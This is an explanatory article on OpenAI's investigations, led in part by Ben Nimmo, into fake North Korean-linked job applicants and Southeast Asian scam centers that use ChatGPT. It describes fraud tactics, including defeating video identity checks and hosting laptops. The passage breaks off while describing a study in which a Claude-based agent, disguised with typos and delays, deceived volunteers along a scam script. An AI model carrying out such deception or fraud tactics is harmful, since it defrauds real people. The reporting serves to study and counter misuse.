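# Ben Nimmo on AI use in North Korean IT worker schemes and scam centers

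## Who Ben Nimmo is and how OpenAI investigates misuse

Ben Nimmo is a principal investigator at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He works on the team that finds and bans people who use the company's AI models to deceive or harm others, and he is the first-named author of the three threat reports OpenAI published in 2025. OpenAI publishes these reports periodically, using case studies to describe the users it has banned for malicious activity. The February report is titled *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, and the June and October reports are both titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. Many of their cases concern political propaganda or hacking. A smaller group concerns fraud by fake applicants for remote technology jobs, whose methods match a known North Korean scheme, and by online scammers in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

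Nimmo's background is, in his words, "about as non-tech as you can imagine". In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a conversation with the CNN anchor Jim Sciutto, he said he studied medieval languages and literature and then worked as a travel writer and a journalist in Eastern Europe. In the Baltic states in the early 2000s, he came across Russian influence operations, in which people try to sway opinion while hiding who they are. From about 2015 he taught himself how such campaigns used social media. He co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and then became the first head of investigations at the analysis company Graphika. He then spent three years at Meta as global lead of threat intelligence. In 2019 he identified and named Spamouflage, a Chinese network that hid political posts among spam about dinners and mountains.

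Nimmo joined OpenAI in the first half of 2024. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the record of a company event that June, lists him as Principal Investigator on the Intelligence and Investigations team. He told the audience that he mainly specialized in influence operations and that the team had other experts for scams. The fraud cases are therefore somewhat outside his main specialty, though he is listed first on the reports that made them public.

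### Two kinds of fraud

In a North Korean IT worker scheme, workers who serve the North Korean state get remote technology jobs under false identities and send most of their pay to the regime. They hide who they are because international sanctions forbid companies from employing them. *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* (Gerut, 2025, in Fortune) describes the usual arrangement. The workers are all men, and many live in groups of four or five in China or Russia. They buy or steal a real person's identity, which can pass a background check, and build a résumé and a LinkedIn profile around it. The employer ships a laptop to a "laptop host" in the country where the worker claims to live. The host keeps the laptop at home and turns it on each morning so that the worker can operate it from abroad.

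The workers then collect real salaries, and some do real work. The highest earners make between $15,000 and $60,000 a month and may keep 30%, while the lowest keep 10%. Those who miss their quotas risk beatings or a forced return home, so one South Korean aid group considers them victims of forced labor as well as fraudsters. Christina Chapman, an American who ran a house full of such laptops near Phoenix, helped workers get jobs at 311 companies under 68 stolen identities. The workers earned $17.1 million, and Chapman made about $177,000. She was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison.

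Gerut reported a United Nations panel of experts' estimate that the whole scheme brings in $250 million to $600 million a year. The FBI's estimate is lower, at hundreds of millions to $1 billion over five years. The two estimates are roughly consistent only near the bottom of the panel's range, since $250 million a year for five years comes to $1.25 billion before the workers take their share.

A scam center is a site, often a guarded compound, where many workers, some of them captives, defraud people online. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) points to extensive public reporting on gangs in Southeast Asia that recruit people with offers of legitimate jobs and then hold them through debt and coercion. The centers use whatever story brings in money. In romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, the scammer builds a false romantic bond and then steers the victim into a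 fake investment. In a task scam, the victim does a trivial online job, watches fictitious earnings grow, and then has to pay to withdraw them.

In OpenAI's *AI Detective Series* (2025), Jack Stubbs, who leads the company's work on scams, cited $12 billion in reported US scam losses for 2024. That total covers scams in general and excludes unreported losses, so it doesn't measure how much the scam compounds take.

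### From a lead to a ban

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests outright. Nimmo's team handles cases that refusals can't resolve. Many are gray-zone requests, such as for a translation, a piece of code or a website, which may be innocent or abusive depending on context. At the 2026 event, Nimmo gave the example of a tweet supporting a political candidate. A voter can ask ChatGPT for one and post it under their own name, while somebody working for Chinese law enforcement can ask for nearly the same thing and post it from a fake American account. A request to tailor a résumé to a job listing is ambiguous in the same way. The investigators therefore look at how a user behaves over time and who else behaves that way.

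Some leads come from other companies. A tip from Meta led to a Cambodian task-scam case in February 2025, and one from WhatsApp led to the scam operation that OpenAI described in July 2026. Another lead came by chance, when scammers texted what looked like a random batch of British phone numbers and one belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The team also runs its own searches. Nimmo recalled that searching for a loosely defined pattern used to return something like 99% false positives. AI agents now work from a rough description and remove most of the false positives before a person looks. In an interview with EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on disinformation, he estimated that AI had made his kind of account analysis roughly 100 times faster, with people still verifying the results. These are his impressions of his own tools, and he gave no measurements to support them.

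Investigators then have to connect a suspicious account to others. The signals Nimmo was willing to list in public were the language of the prompts, the time zone, the subjects a user keeps returning to and whatever the user tells the model about themselves. A Chinese influence operation, for example, might write prompts in Chinese during mainland office hours and later post the English output under American names. In a scam, the same invented employer may turn up in many users' conversations. OpenAI groups accounts that share enough of these traits into a cluster, which it investigates and bans together.

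The investigators also look for the model's output online. In one Russian case, an operator asked for a handful of tweets about Ukraine, and the team found six of them on X, all posted within about half a day. Rewritten text is harder to match, but not always impossible. In February 2025, OpenAI used its own models to compare an Iranian operation's draft with a published article and concluded that the article was highly likely a rewrite. Investigators have less to match in fraud cases. Flirtatious Facebook comments and LinkedIn recruitment posts are public, but scammers use private messages to get victims to send money.

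According to Nimmo, OpenAI's investigators debate a case internally before banning an account. They must consider an innocent explanation, for instance that the suspect is just a person in their own country commenting for their own reasons, and ask how they would disprove it. Colleagues check the evidence, the case needs approval, and some cases fail halfway through. The procedure sounds sensible as he described it, but he gave no figures for how many cases the team drops or how many accounts it bans by mistake, so an outsider cannot judge how well it works.

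After a ban, OpenAI shares what it has learned with other companies and, in fraud cases, with the authorities. For example, in late 2024 it banned a romance-baiting network and sent its findings to Meta. Meta traced the activity to a newly established scam compound in Cambodia and took down far more than OpenAI had sent it. Meta then sent back indicators (technical traces such as account details) that led OpenAI to further scam centers. OpenAI has also shared findings from accounts that it thought might be linked to North Korean hackers, who work separately from the IT workers. While debugging code with ChatGPT, the users revealed web addresses that hosted previously unknown malicious files. OpenAI submitted the addresses to a scanning service, and several security vendors now detect the files.

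OpenAI published its first threat report in February 2024 and had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025. The host of the June 2026 event put the count at 61.

### The four headings and the limits of the view

A typical case study has four headings. Under Actor, OpenAI states which accounts it banned, who probably ran them and how sure it is. Behavior covers how the group worked, including its languages, platforms, other software and division of labor. Completions covers the text the models returned in answer to prompts. Under Impact, OpenAI assesses what the activity achieved.

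The fraud cases of February and June 2025 follow this plan. The October 2025 scam chapter instead discusses several networks together by theme, which makes it harder to tell how much evidence there is for each one. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, uses the headings again. The July 2026 case replaces the Completions section with one on signs of human trafficking.

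OpenAI gets an unusually close view of these operations because operators use ChatGPT for many jobs at once. Its investigators can read drafts before anyone posts them, along with the instructions that produced them. Translation is especially revealing because a scammer who cannot read the victim's language has to paste in the victim's replies too, so ChatGPT receives both sides of the conversation. Operators also use it for internal paperwork. One scam center used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places. A Chinese influence operation had it write a performance review, and the steps described in that review closely matched what investigators saw the operation's accounts doing on social media.

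OpenAI cannot see payments, so it cannot confirm that a victim made a transfer or that an employer paid a fake applicant. It usually learns about victims only when an operator mentions them or pastes in their words. It also sees only some of the messages. In the scam that began with the text to an investigator, the routine follow-up on WhatsApp did not appear to have come from OpenAI's models. Prompts show only what operators say about themselves, which may not be true. A user who claimed to work for China's propaganda department may have been telling the truth, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of it.

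OpenAI also has limited visibility into what banned groups do with other companies' models. Nimmo told Sciutto about an influence operation that OpenAI banned in 2024. Its social media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks, then resumed with text that no longer came from OpenAI's models. Some months later Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that it had caught and banned the same operation. Nimmo did not know where the operators went after that. A ban therefore deprives a group of one tool, and perhaps some weeks of work, but doesn't necessarily stop it.

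### How sure the investigators are

OpenAI uses a few set phrases to show how confident it is in an attribution, and the differences between them matter for the North Korean cases. "Consistent with" means that the observed methods match a pattern someone has already described. In February 2025, OpenAI said the fake applicants' activity was consistent with methods that Microsoft and Google had attributed to an IT worker scheme "potentially connected to North Korea", but that it could not determine the operators' location or nationality. An unrelated gang that had copied the methods would also fit that description. This is presumably why OpenAI labels these cases a "deceptive employment scheme" and leaves North Korea out of the name.

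OpenAI uses "likely" and "very likely" for actual judgments, which in the fraud cases are mostly about location. In October 2025 it wrote that various scam operations likely originated in Cambodia, that one very likely originated in Nigeria and that a scam center was highly likely in Myanmar. It didn't define these terms or give probabilities, so readers can't tell whether "highly likely" is stronger than "very likely". Its usage is still reasonable, in that its confidence falls as a claim becomes more specific. In July 2026 it judged that a network very likely came from Cambodia but only likely operated in or around the city of Poipet. It never went as far as calling the fake applicants "likely North Korean".

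The investigators rate impact on a scale only for influence operations. The Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published, runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a message travels beyond the accounts that planted it. Activity on one platform with no sign of wider pickup is Category 1. Posting on several platforms without real people sharing it is Category 2. Category 4 means that the material appeared in mainstream media, as a Chinese operation's Spanish-language articles did in Peru. OpenAI lowered its rating of one Russian operation from 3 to 2 after outside researchers found that the operation's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. OpenAI was still using the scale in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

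OpenAI doesn't rate the scams or the employment cases on this scale or any other, so readers have no common measure for comparing one fraud with another. It gives no reason for leaving them unrated, but the Breakout Scale would plainly be the wrong measure. Propaganda needs an audience, and anyone can count its views and shares. A scam that reaches one person and takes her savings has succeeded completely, yet it would score at the very bottom. The fraud cases instead include a few sentences about what the operators claimed or what their targets seemed to say. For the fake applicants, OpenAI wrote that assessing the impact would need "inputs from multiple stakeholders".

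### Who signed the reports

Nimmo is the first listed author of all three 2025 reports. His co-authors in February were Albert Zhang, Matthew Richard and Nathaniel Hartley. In June they were Zhang, Sophia Farquhar, Max Murphy and Kimo Bumanglag. The October report lists his co-authors alphabetically: Bumanglag, Michael Flossman, Hartley, Lotus Ruan, Jack Stubbs and Zhang. None of the lists shows which authors worked on which cases.

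Stubbs is the most likely source of much of the scam work. According to an OpenAI speaker page (2025), he leads the effort to detect and disrupt AI-enabled scams and fraud. Like Nimmo, he came from Graphika, and before that he was a Reuters correspondent in Russia and Ukraine. The October 2025 report is the first of the three to include his name.

OpenAI's 2026 scam cases do not identify Nimmo as their investigator or author. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the web page that introduces the February report, lists only "OpenAI" as the author, as does the July case. Nimmo has continued to discuss scams publicly, including the exchange of leads with Meta.

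## The fake job applicants reported in February and June 2025

The people behind the fake applicants in OpenAI's February 2025 report used ChatGPT at every stage of getting and keeping a remote job. For each applicant, they generated a résumé, a cover letter and online profiles, often tailored to a particular job listing. They also invented people who gave references for the applicants and recommended them for openings, so an employer who checked a reference could end up talking to the same operation.

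The scheme still needed some real participants, so the operators had ChatGPT write social media posts seeking people to host laptops at home or lend their identities. OpenAI reproduced one such post, which apparently targeted Americans who wouldn't know what they were helping with.

In interviews, the applicants appear to have asked the models for answers to technical and behavioral questions. OpenAI didn't see them use its speech-to-speech tools, so presumably a person read the answers aloud. Those who seemed to have gotten a job then used ChatGPT to write code, troubleshoot and message coworkers. They also asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls, kept odd hours or logged in from an unauthorized country.

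OpenAI banned dozens of accounts, but the number of fraudsters may have been different, since one person can run several accounts and OpenAI said it could see only a small portion of the activity.

### What had changed by June

In June, OpenAI described what looked like several campaigns. The users in the February case had prompted ChatGPT manually to generate their personas, but some of the users described in June ran scripts in a loop that combined a job description, a list of skills and a persona into a résumé with a consistent work history, education and references. They also asked how to build software to track their applications.

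OpenAI also saw signs of a division of labor. A core group automated the résumés, drafted job ads to hire contractors in different parts of the world, and looked for people in the US to receive laptops. The apparent contractors worked on the applications and drafted messages asking the core group about their pay and the personas they were applying under. Some indicators, which OpenAI did not list, suggested that operators in Africa were posing as applicants.

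The core operators also researched how to control a company laptop from abroad without the employer noticing, and how to feed other video into a live call, which could defeat an identity check that relies on seeing the applicant's face. Some users got help writing small programs that move the mouse or keep a computer awake, possibly to make an unattended laptop seem to be in use. OpenAI didn't report that anyone had fooled an identity check.

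Axios, in *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud*, called the automation and outsourcing a sign of operational maturity and wrote that OpenAI had previously seen AI used only to build fake identities. The latter claim is wrong, because the February case already included interview answers, recruitment posts and work on the job. The June case added the scripts, the contractors and the interest in live video.

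Even those differences may not show that the fraudsters had changed their methods. OpenAI was comparing two partial views, four months apart, of accounts that may have belonged to different people. A group that OpenAI hadn't noticed could already have been running scripts in February. The October 2025 report has no employment case to compare, and OpenAI didn't say why. Perhaps the fake applicants had moved to other models or become harder to spot, or OpenAI simply had nothing new to publish.

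### Were they North Korean?

In June, OpenAI again couldn't tell where the users were, so it again inferred the North Korean connection from a match with published descriptions of the scheme. This time it cited an article by Google's threat intelligence team and a Justice Department announcement of charges against fourteen North Koreans.

Such a match is stronger evidence when few other people do the same things. Most of these behaviors are fairly ordinary on their own. Honest applicants tailor their résumés with AI, and an American secretly working from Portugal might also need an excuse for a foreign login. It is much less common for one operation to invent referees, borrow identities and recruit strangers to keep laptops running. That combination closely resembles the business Christina Chapman ran near Phoenix. The match therefore gives good reason to think that OpenAI found organized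 employment fraud, and it makes North Korea the obvious suspect, though it doesn't show who received the salaries.

OpenAI suspected that some of the people it had banned were contractors hired by the core group. A freelancer in Africa who fills in applications for a fee may not know that the client is North Korean, so even a confirmed location would not show who was behind the fraud. According to Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, the FBI has since said that North Koreans pay South Asian and West African freelancers to apply for as many jobs as possible, or to sit interviews for them. They also pay people, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighboring countries, a fraction of the salary to do the work itself. This makes OpenAI's reading of the contractor messages more plausible, though it doesn't link these particular accounts to North Korea.

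Unrelated fraudsters have reasons to copy the methods, since fake identities and hosted laptops would suit anyone who wants to collect several salaries or sell jobs to people who aren't allowed to hold them. The reasoning could also be circular, because if investigators look for accounts that match the published pattern, the accounts they find will match it. OpenAI did not explain how it found these accounts.

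Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a hacking operation, because AI now gives individuals abilities that once required a skilled team. The same presumably applies to job fraud, since a small gang with a chatbot can produce thousands of fluent résumés.

### An applicant who chose the wrong company

In June 2025 a man applied for a remote job as lead AI architect at Nisos, a security company that investigates job applicants and insider threats for other businesses. Nisos described the case in *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026), where DPRK is the official abbreviation for North Korea. The man claimed to live in Florida. His résumé repeated the skills and some of the wording in the job description, and Nisos concluded that he had probably used an AI chatbot to write it.

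Before the interview, Nisos found three other résumés online under the same name. They listed two different universities and many different employers, but all were linked to the addresses of one real person, whose identity the applicant had probably stolen. The applicant had set up one of the accounts only a month earlier, and it had fewer than five connections.

On the video call, the man kept looking away from the camera. The interviewers asked him about an invented storm, Hurricane George, which they said had hit Florida within the past week. He began his answer with "How can I say?" while looking at another screen, as he did with other questions he couldn't answer from a script. Nisos took this to mean he was waiting for a chatbot to reply. That is plausible, but people speaking a second language also say such things to give themselves time to think. The borrowed identity and conflicting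 résumés are stronger evidence of fraud than his manner in the interview. Nisos still calls him a "suspected" North Korean operative.

The inquiry led to a laptop farm in Florida and then to a larger group. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* describes 22 operatives, each with one to four personas, working under team leads and managers. They coordinated in a private chat server and tracked results on a shared dashboard. Nisos has high confidence that the group was a North Korean state-sponsored cell. It again relies partly on matching methods, but it also had the group's internal messages. At least three operatives mentioned a place called "Tarak", which Nisos thinks is Taraksan in North Korea. It has only moderate confidence that some of them were there. OpenAI published no comparable evidence about its fake applicants.

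### Efficient, but exposed?

OpenAI argued in June that the fake applicants had probably built AI into every step to become more efficient, and that this also exposed them. The second claim makes sense because an employer sees one applicant and LinkedIn sees a profile, whereas OpenAI could see the résumé, the search for a laptop host and the excuse for missing a video call. OpenAI could then tell other companies and the authorities what to look for at each stage.

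OpenAI only knows about the users it caught. If others split their work among several AI companies, or ran a model on their own computers, OpenAI would have seen less of their activity or none of it. Bans may also have had little effect, since a banned user can open another account, and somebody who already has the job keeps it until the employer finds out. OpenAI said it shared its findings with industry peers and authorities, but it didn't report that anyone had lost a job or been arrested as a result.

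OpenAI wrote "likely" because it had no before-and-after measurement of efficiency. According to Nisos's figures, the 22 operatives submitted at least 166,893 applications in about nine months, or nearly 28 per person per day, including weekends. They received at least 76 job offers, about one for every 2,200 applications, so a tool that writes résumés quickly would be useful to them. The cell used résumé generators and a shared dashboard, similar to the software that the June users had asked ChatGPT about.

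Applicants can also reach such numbers without AI. The freelancers the FBI described apply by hand. Employers can also notice mass-produced résumés, a risk that OpenAI didn't discuss. The applicant at Nisos copied the job description so closely that his résumé became one of the clues against him.

### Speed or missing skill

Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion from similar behavior. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, described North Korean workers' competence as "simulated rather than possessed". It said they appeared unable to write code, fix it or communicate professionally without Anthropic's model, Claude, yet they were passing interviews and satisfying their employers.

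By Anthropic's count, 61% of the activity was front-end development, which means building the parts of a website that users see. General programming made up 26%, interview preparation 10%, and work on servers and other back-end systems 3%. Anthropic judged about 80% of the usage consistent with active employment. It also published sample prompts that its investigators had written to illustrate the pattern. In one, a user asks how to use Outlook. In another, the user asks what a coworker's message about the first picnic of the season means.

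North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send out. Anthropic argued that AI had removed this limit, and that one worker could probably now hold several jobs that would have been impossible to manage before.

The usage figures support only part of that. They show what people asked Claude to do, and people seldom ask for help with things they find easy. By 2025 many competent programmers were also handing routine work to AI, so making many routine requests doesn't prove that someone couldn't have done the work alone. The Outlook question would be stronger evidence of inability, but Anthropic didn't say how many users asked anything so basic. It identified the accounts from public reporting and private exchanges with other organizations, and published no test of what the account holders could do unaided.

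Other governments and companies give a more mixed picture. The FBI and its foreign partners wrote in a July 2026 alert that North Korean IT workers often have high-level technical skills. Anthropic (2025) acknowledges in its summary of the case that the scheme began before large language models came into use. The workers evidently managed without AI then, and a worker who lacks a skill can still hire someone who has it. Some operatives in the Nisos cell passed their assignments to outsiders they called "bidders".

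In *AI as tradecraft* (2026), Microsoft calls AI a "force multiplier" for people who remain in charge of their operations. But it also found that AI helps the workers write to colleagues in fluent English and answer technical questions in areas they don't know. A good programmer who writes poor English may need AI only for translation, while a weak programmer may also need it to write code. So AI probably speeds up some workers and makes others employable for the first time. Anthropic claims that AI has lifted the limit on recruitment, but it did not provide the count of workers before and after that would be needed to show this.

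### New evidence in 2026

Microsoft's 2026 findings also cover some activity that OpenAI hadn't seen. A group that Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet asked AI tools for lists of names from a particular culture and matching email addresses. Its workers used a face-swapping app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and reused one portrait, slightly altered, for several applicants. They also disguised their accents with voice-changing software during interviews. In OpenAI's February case, the models had supplied only text. Microsoft said it had disrupted thousands of accounts associated with fraudulent IT workers.

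The latest large prosecution is a reminder that much of the scheme predates these tools. In September 2026, US authorities raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Otto (2026) reported in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* that the Justice Department announced charges against 14 people in October. According to Greig, prosecutors said that two of the accused, both US nationals, hosted laptops between 2019 and 2026 and helped workers use fake documents. They allegedly helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. Their operation would have started about three years before ChatGPT was released. The average of roughly $43,000 per company suggests that many of the jobs were short or part-time.

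On the day of the announcement, the FBI published *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), which warned that the workers were responding to better detection by paying Americans to do more for them. Besides hosting laptops, the Americans appear on camera, attend interviews, and provide fingerprints and urine samples for employment checks. The workers look for people under financial stress and have threatened some of them with violence to keep them involved.

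An applicant can use ChatGPT to write a résumé, but a person still has to take any drug test. The FBI told companies that no single indicator reliably identifies these workers, and advised them to keep checking identities throughout employment. A company that only looks for AI-written answers could easily miss an applicant who has paid an American to sit the interview.

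## Scam centers from February 2025 to July 2026

The first scam case that OpenAI published, in February 2025, involved the romance-baiting network that Meta traced to a new compound in Cambodia. The scammers worked in Chinese while their targets wrote in Japanese or English, so they used ChatGPT mainly to translate each incoming message and then their reply.

The scammers looked for targets by replying to strangers' posts on Facebook, X and Instagram from accounts with pictures of young women. At least some of the pictures came from real models or influencers. The scammers usually approached men who appeared to be over 40, many in the medical professions, and often picked posts about golf, some of which were months or years old. They used ChatGPT to write the comments, which tended to end with a question so that the man would answer.

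If he did, the conversation seems to have moved to direct messages and then, often within days, to a more private app. The "woman" might say she didn't trust social media. The operators gave ChatGPT her biography, including her job, her hobbies and her dabbling in online investment, and sometimes asked for replies in the voice of a flirty young woman. As the messages grew more intimate, she began to mention the money she had made in foreign exchange, cryptocurrency or gold, usually thanks to a relative who worked in finance. She offered to guide the man through his first investment. When he had put money into the trading app and wanted his profits back, she gave an excuse, such as a fee he had to pay first.

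Many of these attempts failed. Some men called out the scam or told the scammer to leave them alone, and some of the public comments got no response. Other conversations mentioned individual transactions worth thousands of dollars, and OpenAI inferred that the scammers had defrauded at least some of their targets. That is probably right, but the scammer could still have been asking for a sum mentioned in a chat.

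The February report also described a task scam, apparently run from Cambodia as well, whose operators translated chats between Urdu and English. They advertised pay of around $300 a day for a few hours of writing five-star reviews for luxury brands. A "mentor" trained each recruit on Telegram, where filing 25 to 35 reviews a day made a fictitious balance grow quickly. To withdraw it, recruits had to pay an "activation fee", and the mentor urged them to borrow from friends or family if necessary. OpenAI thought the scam probably had a low success rate because some scammers asked ChatGPT for messages to targets who had stopped replying.

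### Ping, zing and sting in "Wrong Number"

OpenAI named its June 2025 scam case "Wrong Number" after the text message that reached one of its investigators in Britain. The network likely operated from Cambodia and translated between Chinese and languages including Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. OpenAI used the case to introduce its three stages of a scam, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting.

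The ping, or first contact, was a message offering high pay for trivial work or high returns on shares. The network offered more than $5 for a single like on TikTok. OpenAI's investigators found people on online marketplaces selling 1,000 likes for less than $10, or under a cent each, so the scammers were promising more than 500 times the market price. Anyone who answered went first to WhatsApp and then to a mentor on Telegram.

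During the zing, the scammers tried to make the new "employees" enthusiastic. They mixed task instructions with talk of earnings and bonuses, and showed some people how much they had "earned". Others received a small real payment. The scammers encouraged some to recruit new members, and suggested hosting dinners. At least one user had ChatGPT write a conversation in which several invented workers discussed their earnings.

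The sting is the request for money. Scammers might ask a new employee for a deposit of up to several hundred dollars soon after they joined, or an investor for a "handling fee". They told some people to buy cryptocurrency and send it to a "merchant", who would supposedly reimburse them. One such message asked for only £20. That would hardly be worth the scammers' effort, so they were presumably testing whether the person would pay at all before asking for more.

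OpenAI found conversations in which people demanded refunds, so at least some had paid. It also saw real users defending the fake companies on social media. According to public reports that OpenAI cited, some of these companies used part of new recruits' joining fees to pay existing recruits just enough to keep them interested. Some of the defenders may therefore have received this money without yet knowing where it came from.

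Most of the text that the network produced with ChatGPT was translation of the conversations that followed the cold messages. A scam center would otherwise need staff who speak Swahili or German for those conversations.

### The "existing playbooks" conclusion

In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that most of the scammers it had disrupted were fitting AI into "existing scam playbooks" rather than building new ones around it. Every scam operation it had banned that year used AI mainly to save effort and reach more people, typically by translating, writing messages and producing social media posts.

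One of its examples was a network, likely in Cambodia, that sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers. The messages invited people to WhatsApp groups whose names resembled that of a legitimate investment firm. Anyone who joined soon saw about half a dozen members discussing investments. One posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying confidence and experience. The scammers had scripted the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. Eventually the "expert" would suggest that the newcomer invest too. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers told people that a competitor had falsely reported them.

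This example fits the conclusion well because swindlers planted fake customers in crowds long before chatbots existed. The scammers no longer needed even one person who could write convincing English, let alone six.

A scam center, highly likely in Myanmar, used ChatGPT for its frauds and also to draw up schedules, allocate dormitory places, draft internal announcements and manage its financial accounts. Some operators asked it about the criminal penalties for online scamming. OpenAI did not say whether they might have been bosses weighing the risk or captives worried about being prosecuted themselves.

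The operators of a Nigerian investment scam used ChatGPT in a more unusual way. They asked it how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media ads, then had it check their ads against the platform's rules. The fake investment they advertised was the same kind that other scammers were selling.

The conclusion convincingly describes the stories scammers tell, since the attractive stranger, the easy job and the risk-free investment all predate ChatGPT. It is less informative about how much work the scams take. If one worker can now tell the same story to ten times as many people, the number of victims could rise without any change in the playbook. OpenAI published no figures on how many targets a worker handled with and without AI. OpenAI would also be unlikely to notice a group that had automated everything with another company's model.

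### "Date Bait" and its chatbot

In February 2026, OpenAI described a network it called "Date Bait" that went further in replacing workers with AI. The network very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia with ads for "Klub Romantis", a fake dating and escort service. The scammers aimed the ads at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It offered a menu of women and relationships, then sent the man to Telegram with a promo code.

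On Telegram, human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside automated software that called OpenAI's models directly. The receptionists became more romantic and sexually explicit, and invited the man to join a dating platform. The platform showed him "available girls" and a stream of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on completing "missions" and winning prizes. A mentor then took over and pressed him to complete missions himself. Each mission required a larger payment than the last, for example to buy a VIP card, support a chosen woman in a competition or cover a hotel deposit.

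The scammers called the final and largest payment the "kill". They had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the amount they hoped to take in the kill. They blocked each victim once he had sent as much as he could. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked the model for tax advice.

OpenAI first described the scam as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but in its section on impact it wrote only that the scammers might have been in contact with hundreds of people at once and making thousands of dollars a day. The second, more cautious description is better supported, because the main evidence was what the scammers themselves had typed, which OpenAI could not verify.

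OpenAI's report converts one sum incorrectly. It reproduces a letter telling a victim to pay Rp 20,500,000 to correct an invented data error, and gives this as $12,000. Bank Indonesia's *Performance of Rupiah Stability Indicators (13th February 2026)* (2026) gives a rate of Rp 16,810 to the dollar, which makes the demand about $1,220, so OpenAI's figure is about ten times too high. Takings of thousands of dollars a day are still possible, because two such payments would be enough.

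"Date Bait" combined two existing types of scam, the romance scam and the task scam. Its new feature was a chatbot that could hold the first conversation automatically, so the scammers needed workers only for men who had already shown interest. OpenAI called the combination of manual prompting and an automated chatbot unusual. It also thought the targeted ads were a key driver of engagement, so the chatbot may have saved labor without doing much to attract victims. The case therefore supports OpenAI's conclusion about the scammers' methods of persuasion, but suggests that the way scams were staffed had started to change.

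The same report described "False Witness", a network very likely in Cambodia. It posed as at least six law firms and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams, demanding fees in advance. It used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to make fake membership cards for lawyers.

### The people doing the typing

In July 2026, OpenAI described a network around Poipet, Cambodia, that ran romance, investment, gambling and fake police scams at the same time. Its users also kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and created ads for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. Some conversations referred to apparent detention, escape attempts and the criminal liability of people forced to work in scams, but OpenAI couldn't determine any individual's circumstances.

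Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) includes an account of doing such work that Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, gave Reuters. A recruitment agency had promised him a customer service job in Bangkok. He said he was abducted at the airport and spent four months in KK Park, a heavily guarded compound just inside Myanmar, in a room with hundreds of other forced laborers. Many of them used the free version of ChatGPT.

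Okindo's job was to defraud American real estate agents. He found them on property websites and posed as a wealthy investor, such as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer who had made money in cryptocurrency. He used ChatGPT to sound American. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or a local housing market, he pasted the question into the chatbot and sent back a credible answer.

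Okindo's bosses gave him a day-by-day script for the week that set out when to talk about property and when to bring up cryptocurrency. They expected him to get at least two agents a day to deposit money. He approached dozens of agents a week, so meeting the quota would have required a very high success rate. Workers who missed their targets faced humiliation, beatings and shocks from electric batons. Okindo got out in April 2025, after Thailand cut off electricity to the compound and his captors had to release some of their workers.

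Reuters could not verify every part of his story. An anti-trafficking group involved in his rescue confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from scam compounds, and his account broadly matched those of about a dozen other forced laborers Reuters had interviewed.

His account largely supports OpenAI's conclusion, because the bosses had a fixed script and ChatGPT helped workers follow it. Okindo also said he used the chatbot to improvise new approaches, some of which fooled people who had already lost money to fraud. A Burmese man who worked in another compound told Reuters that ChatGPT had transformed his job. Its poems and flirtatious messages let him woo dozens of targets at once, and he thought the writing made victims trust him more.

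### Could a machine do the job?

Reuters relied on a small number of witnesses. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 scam compound insiders and five victims for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 held more senior roles, such as manager, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day.

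Aid groups and survivor networks helped find the interviewees, so they weren't a random sample of scam workers. Still, it is hard to explain why all 34 interviewees reported the practice unless it was very common. The workers had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, for fear of Chinese government surveillance. Thirty of them reported using VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT.

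The insiders said compounds routinely used AI to polish drafts, translate, and write replies from pasted chat histories. OpenAI had seen similar uses in its own cases. Some compounds were also experimenting with AI-written opening messages and shared collections of successful prompts, or with using AI to let one operator answer several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues heard of no scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than automated access to the models.

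The researchers also estimated how much of the work AI might take over. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by text and from scripts. Senior staff handled the final theft. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labor generally, but the detailed count comes from that single division.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do this work by having volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its software delayed the replies, added small typos and kept daily summaries so the agent could refer to earlier conversations. Both partners followed a seven-day plan adapted from real scam playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood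 in for a fake trading platform.

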